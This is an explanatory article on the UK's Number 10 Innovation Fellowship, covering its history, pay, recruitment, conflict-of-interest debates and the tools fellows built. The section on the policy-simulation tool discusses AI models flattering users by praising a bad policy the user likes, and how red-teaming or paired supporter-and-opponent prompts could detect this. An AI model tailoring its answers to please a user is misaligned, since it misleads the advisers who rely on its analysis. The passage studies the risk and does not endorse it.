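# The Number 10 Innovation Fellowship

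## What the fellowship is and how it has changed since 2020

The Number 10 Innovation Fellowship is a British government programme that hires engineers, data scientists and other technologists from outside the civil service for fixed terms, usually of 6 to 12 months. The data science team at 10 Downing Street, known as 10DS, runs it. Fellows build software and analyse data, either for the Prime Minister's staff in Downing Street or in a department or specialist AI team elsewhere in government. Officials call a term a "tour of duty". Twelve months is typical, according to the No10 Innovation Fellowship, and fellows can either sign a contract with the government or come on secondment, staying on an outside employer's payroll.

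Eoin Mulgrew, head of digital transformation at Downing Street, leads the fellowship. In *Rewiring the State* (2026), a talk to a conference of AI engineers, he divided the work of 10DS into two kinds. For quick jobs, an engineer sits with a group of policy advisers, lawyers or press officers, watches how they work and where they lose time, and builds a tool with them, often within a couple of weeks. The software industry calls people in this role forward-deployed engineers. For more complex problems, such as the backlog of court cases, 10DS lends people to another team or department, sometimes for a long time. The talk ended with an invitation to apply, so it is better evidence of how 10DS wants to work than of how well its projects turn out.

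The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds digital services that departments share, such as the GOV.UK website, launched the fellowship jointly with 10 Downing Street (No 10), the Prime Minister's office and residence. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, paid for it at the start. In July 2026, it became unclear which department would house GDS, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

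10DS dates from mid-2020, the first months of the pandemic. Laura Gilbert, its founding director, worked there from September 2020 to January 2025, according to a Vector Institute biography. A summer 2026 job advert, *No10 AI Engineer*, gives the team two official purposes. The first is to put the best available evidence in front of the Prime Minister and No 10 staff, combining data science with clear explanation, so that they become "intelligent customers of analysis". The second is to push the rest of central government to change, by challenging departments and working with them on shared problems. This is mostly work for analysts, but the team's engineering work has also grown, and by 2026 10DS was "quite radically scaling up" its ability to build AI tools, as Mulgrew put it.

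### The launch and the first cohort

Computer Weekly's *UK launches fellowship to attract tech talent to government* (2021) reports that the government first announced the fellowship in June 2020, alongside plans to raise research spending and draw skilled people to Britain. According to Computer Weekly's *Government publishes long-promised national data strategy*, ministers gave more detail with the strategy that September, promising ten fellowships a year, each lasting 12 to 24 months, with the first cohort starting in April 2021. The fellows were to work with 10DS and the Government Digital Service.

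Applications were open from 10 to 28 March 2021. The UK government's announcement, *Government launches new fellowship programme to attract top tech talent* (2021), kept the figure of around ten fellows a year and set the term at one year. The Government Digital Service's *Introduction to the No.10 Fellowship Programme* (2021), posted the same day, added that fellows would hold the rank of deputy director, the lowest grade in the senior civil service, and could stay for a second year. They would keep a fifth of their time for training, networking and their own projects.

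That rank fits the original idea, which was to recruit people who might go on to run things in government. The organisers modelled the fellowship on the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a scheme they believed had produced such people. The White House started it in 2012 to bring technologists into US federal agencies. The Government Digital Service wrote that over half the fellows in the American programme and a similar Canadian one had gone on to win senior government posts. Its account of the American record was imprecise in places. For example, it treated Blue Button, which lets patients download their medical records, as part of healthcare.gov, the American health insurance marketplace. Trendall (2021) reported in *Downing Street fellowship hopes to lure ‘top tech talent’ to Whitehall* that Clara Tsao, president of the foundation that ran the White House programme, sat on the British fellowship's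 advisory board. Joanna Davinson, head of the government's new Central Digital and Data Office, chaired the board, whose other members included the European head of Google Ventures and a professor of entrepreneurship.

Twenty-six departments and agencies submitted 46 bids for fellows, and the organisers chose five. That suggests real demand inside government, but the Cabinet Office was funding the programme, so we can't tell from the bids what departments would have paid themselves. The table lists the five winning projects alongside the fellows whom the government named eight months later in *Introducing the Number 10 Innovation Fellows* (2021).

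| Department | Project advertised in March 2021 | Fellows named in November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | "Serious games": deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to help plan military operations | None |
| Department for Education | Digital tools in education | Helen Balinsky, Joe Blair |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Data to address humanitarian crises | Johannes Petrat, Onyeka Onyekwelu |
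| Department of Health and Social Care | Data tools against Covid-19 "and beyond" | Nicole Kayode and Rudy Benfredj at NHSX, the health service's technology unit; Daniel James at the Joint Biosecurity Centre |
| Ministry of Justice | Digital tools to manage offenders in the community | None |

The government had planned for about ten fellows to start in April, but seven joined, and they started late. An April start was already no longer feasible when applications opened, because shortlisted candidates were due to give short presentations in mid-April and have interviews afterwards. When the government introduced the cohort on 4 November 2021, it referred to the fellows' work "over the next 11 months", which would mean their year began around October.

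The November list has no defence or justice project. When the government introduced the cohort, it described four pieces of work, two of them in health, and did not explain why the other two were missing. The shortfall of three fellows is consistent with two unfilled projects, and the organisers may not have found suitable people, but the departments may equally have dropped out. The missing defence project is more surprising than the missing justice one, because Petrat, who went to the Foreign Office, had previously worked on simulations for military planners, which is close to what the Ministry of Defence had asked for.

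Only some of the seven were engineers by trade. Balinsky had been a research scientist at Hewlett-Packard and its successor HP for more than twenty years, and held 50 patents. James had a background in bioinformatics and had been chief product officer of a start-up. Kayode and Benfredj had each founded a health technology company, Blair had led product development at a firm whose online support most English schools use, and Onyekwelu came from policy advocacy and public engagement. This is a sensible mix for a programme looking for future leaders in digital government, but a team that needed working software in a fortnight would probably have chosen differently, as 10DS later did.

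### The turn to AI engineers

Mulgrew spent three years in the Cabinet Office working on the government's data systems and its hiring of specialists, then joined 10DS in March 2023 and took over the fellowship. In *Transforming government through innovation*, a Government Transformation interview from some time after the riots of summer 2024, Mulgrew described turning the programme into a way to bring engineers and developers from industry into government.

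In the second round of applications, the organisers looked for a narrower range of people. The call for candidates included the line "this year we are recruiting predominantly AI and automation specialists". The organisers still wanted small teams working on projects that they could finish within a year. UKAuthority reported that fellows would come for 6 to 12 months, with an extension possible.

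The date of this round is uncertain because UKAuthority's report is undated, but 2023 is the most likely year. Mulgrew arrived that March, and in November the government founded the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team that builds AI tools for the public sector. Mulgrew says fellows made up most of i.AI's original technical staff, which is easier to explain if a round aimed at AI specialists had already taken place. This inference is not firm, because members of the first cohort could have filled some of those posts.

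The fellowship had taken on 14 people by July 2024, according to *Meet Our Fellows* on its website. Only seven had joined in the nearly three years since the first cohort of seven. At the promised rate of about ten a year, the programme would have taken in about thirty people by then. The organisers named among their partners the Foreign Office, i.AI and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The last two did not exist when the first cohort started.

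### Tours of duty under Labour

After winning the general election of July 2024, Labour kept the fellowship and gave it more prominence. On 9 December 2024 Pat McFadden, the senior Cabinet Office minister, called for "innovators" to apply in a speech on reforming the state at University College London's Stratford campus. *‘Let’s make Whitehall more like a start-up’* (Markson, 2024) counted this as the programme's third round. Fellows would serve "tours of duty" of 6 to 12 months and work on Labour's five missions, the broad aims it had campaigned on, which included faster economic growth and a better health service. The UK government's *Pat McFadden vows to make the state "more like a start up"* gave criminal justice and healthcare reform as examples of what they might work on.

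Most of the speech was about other plans. McFadden launched a £100 million fund for "test and learn" teams, groups of officials, data specialists and frontline workers who would try out changes to local services and adjust them as they went. He also wanted prison governors and heads of social work to take secondments in central government. Neither scheme is part of the fellowship, but all three reflect a belief that Whitehall lacks people with hands-on experience. Richard Holden, for the Conservatives, replied that the government should be shrinking the civil service instead.

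Two weeks later, on 23 December, the UK government's *Join Us* said that 10DS would manage and mentor the new fellows. In 2021 the organisers had chosen five departmental projects, then looked for people to fit them. Fellows would now belong to a team at the centre of government, which could assign them to whatever work the Prime Minister prioritised.

The plan grew again in the spring. Sylvester (2025) reported in *Robots at No 10* (The Observer, 27 April) that 10DS was to have 20 innovation fellows, the first starting that week. Sylvester linked the fellows to an "AI ideas" competition that Morgan McSweeney, the Prime Minister's chief of staff, had launched in Whitehall. Some 1,500 officials took part and ten passed the maths test. The best of those ten were to join the fellows after a hackathon, where teams build working prototypes within a time limit. This seems to conflict with Mulgrew's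 statement a year later that the fellowship recruits "exclusively outsiders". The successful officials may have joined 10DS on ordinary civil service terms and worked beside the fellows, or the plan may have changed.

It is unclear whether 10DS ever reached 20. The most recent official total, on the fellowship's website in November 2025, was 14, the same as in July 2024. That figure must have been too low, because Mulgrew had spoken of several new recruits after the summer of 2024, including a physicist who had worked at the Large Hadron Collider, and more were due to start in April 2025.

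### Recruitment all year round

10DS has since replaced the rounds with rolling recruitment, taking applications throughout the year and bringing people in as new priorities come up. By January 2026 it was looking for cloud engineers, AI engineers, forward-deployed engineers, and data analysts to carry out short investigations of policy problems, according to the No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Who are we looking for?*. These jobs have specific technical requirements, whereas the 2021 call asked for people with "strong leadership skills" who had excelled in their field. Imperial College London told its researchers in *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff* that No 10 was expanding the fellowship and wanted AI engineers and frontend developers, who build the parts of a program that users see.

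10DS has also looked for candidates in less usual ways. On 16 and 17 September 2025 it held a hackathon at Imperial for more than 150 technologists, researchers and civil servants. It was the team's first hackathon to take registrations from the public, according to Imperial College London's *Prime Minister’s AI Advisor and Parliamentary Secretary for the Cabinet Office*. The challenges ranged from missed doctors' appointments to gaps in early education, and the judges chose three teams to present their work to a wider audience in No 10. The hackathon was not strictly a recruitment round, but it let 10DS meet the kind of people it wants to hire. An evening at the Design Museum was more directly about recruitment. According to the plan in 10 Downing Street's *No10 Fellowship Networking & Demos*, current fellows would demonstrate their work and guests could discuss applying.

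In April 2026, Opportunities for Youth's *Crack the Code to Join Downing Street* (2026) reported that the fellowship team had hidden a hacking challenge in its website, and that anyone who solved it could email the answer to No 10 and perhaps skip part of the interview process. Opportunities for Youth is a listings site and attributed the detail about interviews to unnamed "insiders", so it may be unreliable.

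### Schemes with similar names

Several other government fellowships are easy to confuse with this one. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds academic research, and ADR UK, which promotes research on the data that public bodies hold, have backed separate data science fellowships at No 10. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the DSIT Fellowship, which seconds expert advisers to its policy teams for two to three days a week over 12 months. The Open-Source AI Fellowship of 2025 is the most similar, since its fellows also build AI tools for the state. But Government Technology's *$1 million AI fellowship to innovate public services* reported that the technology company Meta funded it through a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and that its fellows join i.AI for a year. Not every engineer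 in 10DS is a fellow. The AI engineer's post that the team advertised in summer 2026 was an ordinary civil service job with the standard application process.

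## The case for hiring outsiders on special terms, and the case against

The organisers' argument starts from a shortage of good engineers in government. In his 2026 talk, Mulgrew listed problems that engineers might help with: 7.25 million people on NHS waiting lists, a backlog of about 350,000 court cases, and planning authorities that decide only one application in five on time. He also cited an estimate by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, that AI could bring government productivity gains worth £40 billion a year. Those gains depend on people who can build the tools, and Mulgrew thinks government has been bad at hiring and keeping technical people.

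Pay is the obvious reason, but Mulgrew also blames hierarchy and bureaucracy, which slow work down and put off people who are impatient to get things done. The standard recruitment process makes this worse because it wasn't designed to find exceptional engineers. Mulgrew doesn't want to remove all of this. Some of the slowness comes from safeguards he called "very sensible", since officials have to answer to Parliament and the public.

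Changing these things across a civil service of about 400,000 people would take years, and a small team in Downing Street could not do it alone. So 10DS asked ministers to "take the shackles off" one team. The team would go into departments with No 10's backing, choose much of its own work, pay close to market rates, run its own selection process and hire only outsiders. In return, ministers would find out what such a team could do. Mulgrew called the arrangement "almost like a pilot" and "a hack to get around the system".

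The rule about outsiders is the least obvious part, because a team with its own pay and hiring rules could also recruit the best engineers already in the civil service. Mulgrew argues that he can do the most good by bringing in people who would never otherwise have joined government, and says that they tend to stay. Hiring an official would only move a good engineer from one part of government to another. That is reasonable, but it means that an official who can code as well as a fellow can't get the same terms.

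No 10's backing may be the hardest part to rely on. Mulgrew warned that even with it, getting departments to share data is much harder than people in the technology industry imagine. That backing also depends on how each Prime Minister organises the centre of government. In August 2026, a senior official, Ollie Ilott, was to lead an AI Taskforce in a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). It is unclear how much of the mandate Mulgrew described will survive the change.

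### Pay and secondments

Trendall reported that every fellow in 2021 was to earn £85,000. By December 2025, 10DS was offering a base salary of £85,000 to £150,000, depending on experience, and said it would try to match market rates "where needed". The highest figure, £200,000, comes from *No10 Innovation Fellowship*, a February 2026 listing on an effective altruism website. The listing carries a warning that AI generated its text, so the figure may be wrong.

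| Post | Advertised pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow, 2021 | £85,000 | One year in the senior civil service, with a possible second |
| Fellow, December 2025 | £85,000 to £150,000 | Usually 6 to 12 months, on a contract or secondment |
| Fellow, February 2026 (unofficial listing) | £85,000 to £200,000 | 6 to 12 months, on a contract or secondment |
| 10DS senior data scientist, February 2026 | £73,690 to £107,302 | Permanent |
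| 10DS AI engineer, summer 2026 | £73,690 to £107,302 | Full time, with a civil service pension |

10DS's *Senior Data Scientist* (2026) states that the job is permanent. The AI engineer's advert does not, but it offers the same pay and the usual civil service benefits, so it is a fair comparison.

The lowest-paid fellows may be no better off than AI engineers on the ordinary scale. A new engineer on that scale should expect to start at £73,690, according to 10DS, and the Cabinet Office adds £21,347 a year in pension contributions, for a package of about £95,000. It is unclear what pension, if any, fellows get. The special terms matter much more for experienced people. A fellow on £150,000 earns almost £43,000 more than the best-paid AI engineer on the ordinary scale, though without a permanent job at the end. Even that may not match what a large technology company would pay, and Mulgrew,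 who wants "missionaries, not mercenaries", expects recruits to take pay cuts for the sake of the work.

The government has also changed the rules on who may pay fellows. In 2021 they had to give up pay from their previous employer, according to ITPro's *Government seeks private sector expertise with new fellowship programme*. Now the government allows secondments and will repay the employer up to £85,000.

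If a company pays an engineer £120,000 and lends her to No 10 for a year, the government repays £85,000 and the company bears the other £35,000, plus any pension and tax costs that the repayment doesn't cover. At a salary of £200,000, the company would bear £115,000. A university lending a researcher on £60,000 could get the whole salary back. Secondment therefore gives the government highly paid people for a capped repayment, but only if their employers think the loan is worth paying for.

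### Getting in

Candidates email a CV and a short covering letter. Shortlisted candidates have an introductory call, then a technical exercise and an interview about their work on it. 10DS said in 2025 that the exercise would take about four hours at home. The last stage is a panel interview, where candidates used to give a 15-minute presentation on the AI work they were proudest of and go through some of their own code. By January 2026, according to 10DS, this stage consisted of a presentation, scenario exercises and questions about skills. The organisers aim to hold the final interview within two to three weeks of the first call.

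This is quicker than the ordinary route, but less different from it than Mulgrew's argument might suggest. For the AI engineer's job, 10DS also set a technical test and planned four weeks between the first sift and the interviews. The main difference is that ordinary applicants write a personal statement and have to show civil service "behaviours" such as "Seeing the Big Picture".

Mulgrew puts the fellowship's success rate at 0.7 to 0.8%. Hiring 20 people at that rate would take 2,500 to nearly 2,900 applications. This shows that many people want to join, but it is weak evidence of how good they are, because an application that takes an hour to write will attract many people with little chance of being hired.

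10DS has escaped many of the civil service's rules on pay and recruitment, but it must still follow the rules on nationality and security, so some very good engineers can't apply. The fellowship is open to British, Commonwealth, European Economic Area and Swiss citizens, and to some Turkish nationals. Certain security posts are for British citizens only. Applicants also need the right to work in Britain, and 10DS does not sponsor visas. Other nationals, including Americans, may be able to come on secondment, but they still need permission to work. Fellows may have to pass Security Check, a level of vetting that normally requires five years' residence in the UK.

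### Training the people already there

The government could instead spend the money on officials. They already know how their departments work, and most will still be there in two years, whereas a fellow may leave soon after learning whom to ask for data. Dave Penman, general secretary of the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, made a version of this argument after McFadden called for tours of duty in December 2024. He accepted that government struggles to get cutting-edge skills, but said it also had to recruit or develop people with those skills, and then keep them, to avoid continually "paying top dollar" outside.

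Mulgrew largely agrees, and he runs a training programme, Evidence House, as well as the fellowship. Evidence House, which 10DS launched in January 2023, teaches civil servants programming, data science and AI, then puts them into teams at hackathons to work on government problems. *Delivering government innovation with Evidence House* (Modern Civil Service, 2023) reported that five members were to join the National Crime Agency on secondment after a hackathon on fraud. Mulgrew told Government Transformation that it was "much better to improve the capability of the people you have" than to replace them.

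He reported 24,500 hours of training in a year for over 1,000 people, which is at most about three working days each. Civil Service Careers' *What is Evidence House?* gives a lower figure, 17,500 hours, for the first year, so the two probably cover different periods. Both figures measure attendance, so we can't tell from them what people could do afterwards. Three days of training can introduce an analyst to Python, but it takes far longer to train an engineer who can build a secure service for ministers.

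The best evidence for the officials is Redbox, an AI tool for civil servants that Mulgrew says came out of an Evidence House hackathon. It found the relevant passages in a user's documents and passed them to a language model to write an answer. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* says that the organisation's staff joined the cross-departmental team through Evidence House and worked mainly on getting the tool to cite its sources. i.AI developed Redbox further, and over 6,000 civil servants used it.

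i.AI announced in October 2025 that it would close Redbox, according to i.AI's *Insights*, and retired the code in December. Explaining the closure of Redbox and several other pilots to MPs the following spring, a minister said that newer, widely available platforms had overtaken several of them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department got Redbox running in a month in 2024 with shared code and staff on secondment, then turned it from a general chatbot into a set of tools for particular jobs, such as checking submissions to ministers.

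So a few days of hacking by existing staff led to something that thousands of their colleagues used. Officials and outsiders weren't competing, though, because most of i.AI's original engineers were fellows. The organisers reply to Penman that government needs both groups. A ministerial answer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *10 Downing Street* lists the fellowship and Evidence House as parts of one programme, and Evidence House members work alongside fellows on some projects. Their reply is a good argument against abolishing the fellowship, but Penman's point about keeping skilled people still stands, since training makes officials more attractive to other employers.

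### Changing the rules for everyone

If low pay and slow recruitment keep engineers out of government, it could fix both problems for every department instead of exempting one team from the usual rules. An exemption might delay that reform, because ministers who can get good engineers quickly through the fellowship have less reason to care how long it takes a hospital or a benefits office to hire one.

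The exemption also looks odd within 10DS. The fellowship's description and the summer 2026 advert for an ordinary post list almost word for word the same essential requirements for an AI engineer. Two people with the same skills could work side by side on quite different pay. A fellow's short contract justifies some extra pay, but the arrangement could easily cause resentment.

In *Pat McFadden starts a long haul on public sector reform*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Thomas and Davison welcomed the expansion of the fellowship but thought that changing the state would take deeper reform, including of how departments get their budgets and account for them. They wrote that outsiders often struggle in government because career officials can see them as naive. They illustrated this general warning with the friction between departments and the Government Digital Service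 over GOV.UK Verify, an online identity system, and not with evidence about fellows.

At a hearing recorded in *The work of the Cabinet Office* (2024), Simon Hoare, chair of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which oversees the civil service for the Commons, worried that buying in experts ad hoc while relying on generalists was part of a move away from long-term expertise among permanent officials. McFadden defended tours of duty as a way for people to help without making a career of government.

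McFadden had promised wider reform the day before. In *Reform of the state has to deliver for the people* (McFadden, 2024), the speech announcing more fellows, he called the application process for outsiders "mind bogglingly bureaucratic" and said the critical thing was to ask coders to code. Pay is also somewhat flexible. 10DS can offer AI engineers up to £33,612 above the minimum for their technical skills, and in 2026 the government was still refining its pay framework for digital staff.

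Mulgrew replies that he wants the special terms to become normal, and that a working example will persuade ministers faster than another argument about pay. This is plausible, but if 10DS is still an exception in five years, the critics will have been right that it was a substitute for reform.

### Conflicts of interest

Fellows once had to give up their old employer's pay, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Secondments brought it back, because an engineer from a technology company can now help No 10 choose its software while the company pays her and expects her to return. Even if she is honest, she may prefer the tools she knows, or go back with a good idea of what the government plans to buy. A company that has contributed £35,000 to her salary may also hope for something in return.

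At the December 2024 hearing, however, Hoare worried that overly strict rules from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, then the watchdog for jobs taken by former ministers and senior officials, would deter experts who needed to go back to their old work. Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, agreed that the rules could be "a massive deterrent". She said fellows did not come in on full civil service terms, and that secondments and bespoke arrangements gave them "a clear exit path".

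The best reply to the worry about conflicts of interest is that a specialist won't come if she can't return to her own field afterwards. But the details of those bespoke arrangements then matter, and 10DS's published terms omit them. A secondment requires the employer's agreement and pre-employment checks, but the terms do not mention conflicts of interest or what a fellow may work on after returning.

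Some general rules may apply to fellows. DSIT publishes the advice it gives to departing senior civil servants about outside jobs, starting at deputy director, the grade that the 2021 fellows held. It is less clear whether this would cover a secondee who returns to her old job. Fellows posted to a department may also come under its conflict rules. DSIT told MPs in 2023 that its usual conflict rules applied to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. But it would not publish the measures it had agreed with the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, because they were commercially sensitive.

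Most of the public criticism is about secondments elsewhere in government. Shone (2026) reported for openDemocracy, in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the technology firm Faculty had all placed staff in DSIT. Laura Gilbert, the founding director of 10DS, left government and soon returned on secondment, which Shone saw as a potential loophole in the rules on former officials. Gilbert told openDemocracy that she had gone back briefly, on secondment from the Ellison Institute, to hand over her team. Ramsay (2026) reported in *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it* that the Treasury took 41 people on secondment in the year to September 2026 and refused to name the companies that sent them.

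The government can publish safeguards when MPs press it. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the research funding agency ARIA, took a job with the AI company Anthropic. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether some conflicts of interest were too serious to manage by keeping a person out of certain decisions. Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later but agreed to stay until November. McDonald (2026), the science minister, listed the conditions for that period: Clifford would stay out of decisions that might favour Anthropic, ARIA would sign no partnerships with the company, and ARIA would report to the department every fortnight.

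Similar conditions would be harder to apply to a fellow, because an engineer in a small team may choose between companies' AI models as part of her daily work. But 10DS could at least name each secondee's employer and say which purchasing decisions she must stay out of.

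## What fellows have built, and how good the evidence is

Ministers agreed to the special terms partly to find out what a small team of outsiders could do. By 2026 Mulgrew was telling engineers that 10DS was "already saving money" and launching public services at unprecedented speed. People outside government can check only some of these claims. Mulgrew said much of the work inside No 10 was too sensitive to show, and he gave few figures for how well the rest performs. The best evidence concerns Extract, a tool for old planning records, but fellows were only some of the people who worked on it.

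### The first cohort

When the second round opened, the organisers listed some of the first round's achievements, UKAuthority reported. Fellows had used real-time data to help protect vulnerable children and developed a digital strategy for the Department for Education. They had also built a data tool to support clinical research, infrastructure for health data research, and an interface that lets software use community health data to identify infectious diseases.

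The organisers did not say who did what. The fellows' postings suggest that Daniel James worked on infectious diseases, Nicole Kayode and Rudy Benfredj on research data, and Helen Balinsky and Joe Blair on the education strategy. The list omits the Foreign Office's humanitarian project, but it was only a selection of highlights, so that project may have produced something.

The organisers gave no user numbers or outcomes, so the list is better evidence of what fellows worked on than of what changed. A strategy only helps if the department follows it, and "real time insights" about children could mean a system that social workers open every morning or a prototype that a few officials saw once.

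### Riots, a health tool and major projects

Mulgrew told Government Transformation that a fellow had delivered tools in 48 hours that senior leaders and COBRA, the government's emergency committee, used to limit the effects of the summer 2024 riots. The fellow, whom he did not name, was an expert in using AI to analyse images of buildings and streets. The UK government repeated the claim in vaguer terms on a recruiting page.

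Neither account explains what the tools did. The fellow's background suggests that they worked with maps or images, but that is a guess. The speed is believable, because a specialist who already has the right code can adapt it in two days. The effect is much harder to establish, because police and courts were responding at the same time. Even someone inside COBRA would struggle to isolate what the tools contributed.

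Mulgrew also described a fellow who had spent half of the previous year building "a really cool health tech solution" that was going to clinical trial. A good trial would give stronger evidence than any other project here has, because it could compare patients treated with and without the tool. But Mulgrew didn't name the tool or the illness, so an outsider can't look up the trial or find out whether it went ahead.

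Another unnamed fellow worked at the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which oversaw the government's largest projects. The authority had a lot of data on them and wanted earlier warning of problems. The fellow worked alongside its project experts and built a tool to show how a project was doing and what obstacles it faced. Nick Smallwood, the authority's chief executive, praised the tool in the No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Testimonials*. He is a better witness than Mulgrew because his own staff were to use it. However, the fellowship published his words to attract applicants, and his main claim was a prediction that the tool "will accelerate our understanding of issues".

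### The £1.5 million statute-book analysis

Mulgrew's clearest example of saving money is an AI tool that analyses the statute book, the whole body of UK legislation. The Cabinet Office was about to pay an outside law firm £1.5 million for this analysis. Instead, a 10DS engineer joined a team of in-house lawyers for a couple of weeks and built the tool, which the lawyers can rerun at any time. Mulgrew said the firm would have worked more slowly than the government makes new law, so the Cabinet Office would eventually have had to buy the analysis again. He did not say whether the engineer was a fellow.

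This is probably the tool that the Attorney General described to the House of Lords that spring. Hermer (2026) said in *Government Departments* that the Cabinet Office and No 10 had developed an AI tool to find laws that oblige public bodies to publish reports or hold consultations. The government expects every department to use it to identify disproportionate duties, unless there is a good reason not to. Hermer did not mention the law firm, but the builders, the subject and the timing all match.

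Two weeks of a £150,000 salary comes to about £5,800, which would make the saving more than 99%. That leaves out most of the costs. The government has not given figures for these, but some assumptions show how large they might be. Lex, an earlier AI tool for legal research, indexes more than 1.5 million sections of legislation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. Suppose that one section in a hundred contains a duty, and that the new tool finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about 29,100 sections for lawyers to check.

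| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Two weeks at £150,000 a year | £5,800 |
| Lawyers helping to build the tool | Three people for two weeks, each costing £100,000 a year | £11,500 |
| Running the AI model once | 1.5 million sections at 2p each | £30,000 |
| Lawyers checking the results | 29,100 sections at five minutes each, at about £61 an hour | £147,000 |
| Total | | £194,300 |

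On these assumptions, the work costs about an eighth of the law firm's price. The true costs could be several times higher and still leave a saving, and officials would have had to spend time on the firm's analysis too. So the tool probably saves money if it does the same job as the firm and its answers are good enough.

The evidence on accuracy is thin. Hermer said in June that the government had tested the tool on a small set of laws from several departments, rather than piloting it in a single department, and had found "very high accuracy" before applying it more widely. He gave no figure, and accuracy is a misleading measure when the tool is looking for something rare. In the example above, a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% of sections correctly but find no duties. The tool in the example finds 95% of duties, but slightly more than half of its flags are false alarms.

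These mistakes are tolerable for this purpose because a missed duty stays in force and a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm. They would matter much more if a department used the results as a complete list of its legal obligations.

It is also unclear whether the tool does all of the law firm's job. Hermer said it finds duties but does not indicate whether they are useful. If the Cabinet Office had wanted the firm to judge usefulness too, its own officials now have to do that, and the two weeks of engineering replaced only part of the £1.5 million of work. Mulgrew said 10DS might release the code, which would let outside lawyers try the tool on laws they know well.

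### Simulating policy, and the problem of flattery

10DS has also given policy teams in No 10 a tool for estimating the effects of a decision before ministers take it. Mulgrew demonstrated it by showing how changes to universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, might affect household finances. He said that good modelling now informed far more decisions, and faster, without necessarily replacing human analysts.

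He did not name the software behind it. One candidate is PolicyEngine, a free model of the tax and benefit system whose code anyone can inspect. Nikhil Woodruff, who co-founded the non-profit that makes it, spent six months as a fellow adapting it for government, according to PolicyEngine. The model calculates taxes and benefits for each household in a survey under a given set of rules, then weights the results to represent the whole population. Comparing the results under current and proposed rules shows who would gain or lose. The model is static, meaning it assumes people don't change their behaviour. It could show how much income families would lose from a benefit cut, but not how many people would work longer hours to make up for it.

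HM Treasury's *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024), published in the government's register of algorithmic tools, provides a partial check by comparing PolicyEngine with the department's existing model. For national insurance, a tax on earnings, almost 60% of the results were within 0.5% of each other, which the Treasury considered very accurate. The income tax results were "less promising", probably because officials struggled to find matching figures in the two models. The Treasury was not using PolicyEngine in December 2024, and planned more tests. The comparison is useful for showing whether the two models agree, but both could be wrong about the same households. 10DS may also have built its simulation on something other than PolicyEngine.

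At the end of Mulgrew's talk, an audience member asked whether the policy tool flatters its users. AI models often agree with whoever is talking to them, so an adviser who likes a bad policy could lead the tool to praise it. Mulgrew called this "a very real risk", but said 10DS had seen little of it because the team had red-teamed the models, deliberately trying to make them fail, before anyone used them. The team also coaches users on the risk.

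If the tool relies on a model like PolicyEngine for its calculations, flattery shouldn't change the numbers, but it could still affect which households or years the tool looks at and how it describes the results. For example, the tool could report a benefit cut accurately but open with the money saved and mention the poorest families last. 10DS could measure this by submitting the same policy twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and comparing the answers. Mulgrew gave no results from the tests his team ran, so we can't tell how well the tool would do.

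### Delivery reports, dashboards and a secret launch

No 10 follows major projects and manifesto promises through reports from departments, which have an obvious reason to make their work look good. 10DS built a tool to challenge these reports. It takes into account a department's latest claims and its record: whether it tends to be too optimistic, whether its plans for dealing with risks usually work, and whether it rates too many risks as amber. Amber, the middle rating, is a safe choice for an official who wants neither to raise the alarm nor to promise success.

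Mulgrew said that the team had built the tool a couple of weeks earlier and that it was already in daily use. That suggests it is useful, because busy staff soon abandon tools that waste their time. But nobody could yet know whether its warnings were right. 10DS would have to wait several months, then check whether the projects the tool had flagged ran into more trouble than the others. The check is worth making because a false warning could lead the Prime Minister to lose confidence in a department.

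The team's dashboards are public, and 10DS had published two in two months. One went online on 29 January 2026 and tracks the AI Opportunities Action Plan that Matt Clifford drafted for the government. Mulgrew said the government had never before published a dashboard tracking delivery, but the editors' notes to the talk do not confirm this. The dashboards make it easier to hold ministers to their promises, though the government is reporting on its own progress.

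Mulgrew's most impressive claim about speed concerned a public service that he wouldn't name. He said his team had thought of it two months earlier, a minister would launch it in two and a half weeks, and millions of people would use it. Such a project, he said, might normally spend a year or more in "discovery", the stage at which a government team studies a problem before building anything. Going from idea to national launch in under three months would be strong evidence for his approach. But he gave too few details to match the service to a particular launch, so unless 10DS names it, readers can't check whether it opened on time or how many people used it.

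### Extract

English councils keep many of their planning rules in old paper files and scans. Extract turns three kinds of document into digital records: those that set conservation area boundaries, those that protect particular trees, and Article 4 directions, which remove an owner's right to make certain changes without planning permission. The AI finds the map in a document, matches it to a modern map and traces the relevant shapes. The software then converts the shapes into coordinates, and a council officer checks and corrects the draft.

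Mulgrew said that "a bunch of our people" had worked on Extract. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) credits i.AI, working with the digital planning team at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. The firm Boring Magic says in *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026) that it conceived and coordinated the project from November 2024. Fellows may have done important work on Extract, but their share can't be separated from everyone else's.

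i.AI's *Extract evaluation* (2026) tested the tool on 413 documents that already had digital records. For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, it counted a draft as good if its boundary overlapped the existing one by at least 80%. For tree orders, at least 80% of the trees and wooded areas had to be close to the right place.

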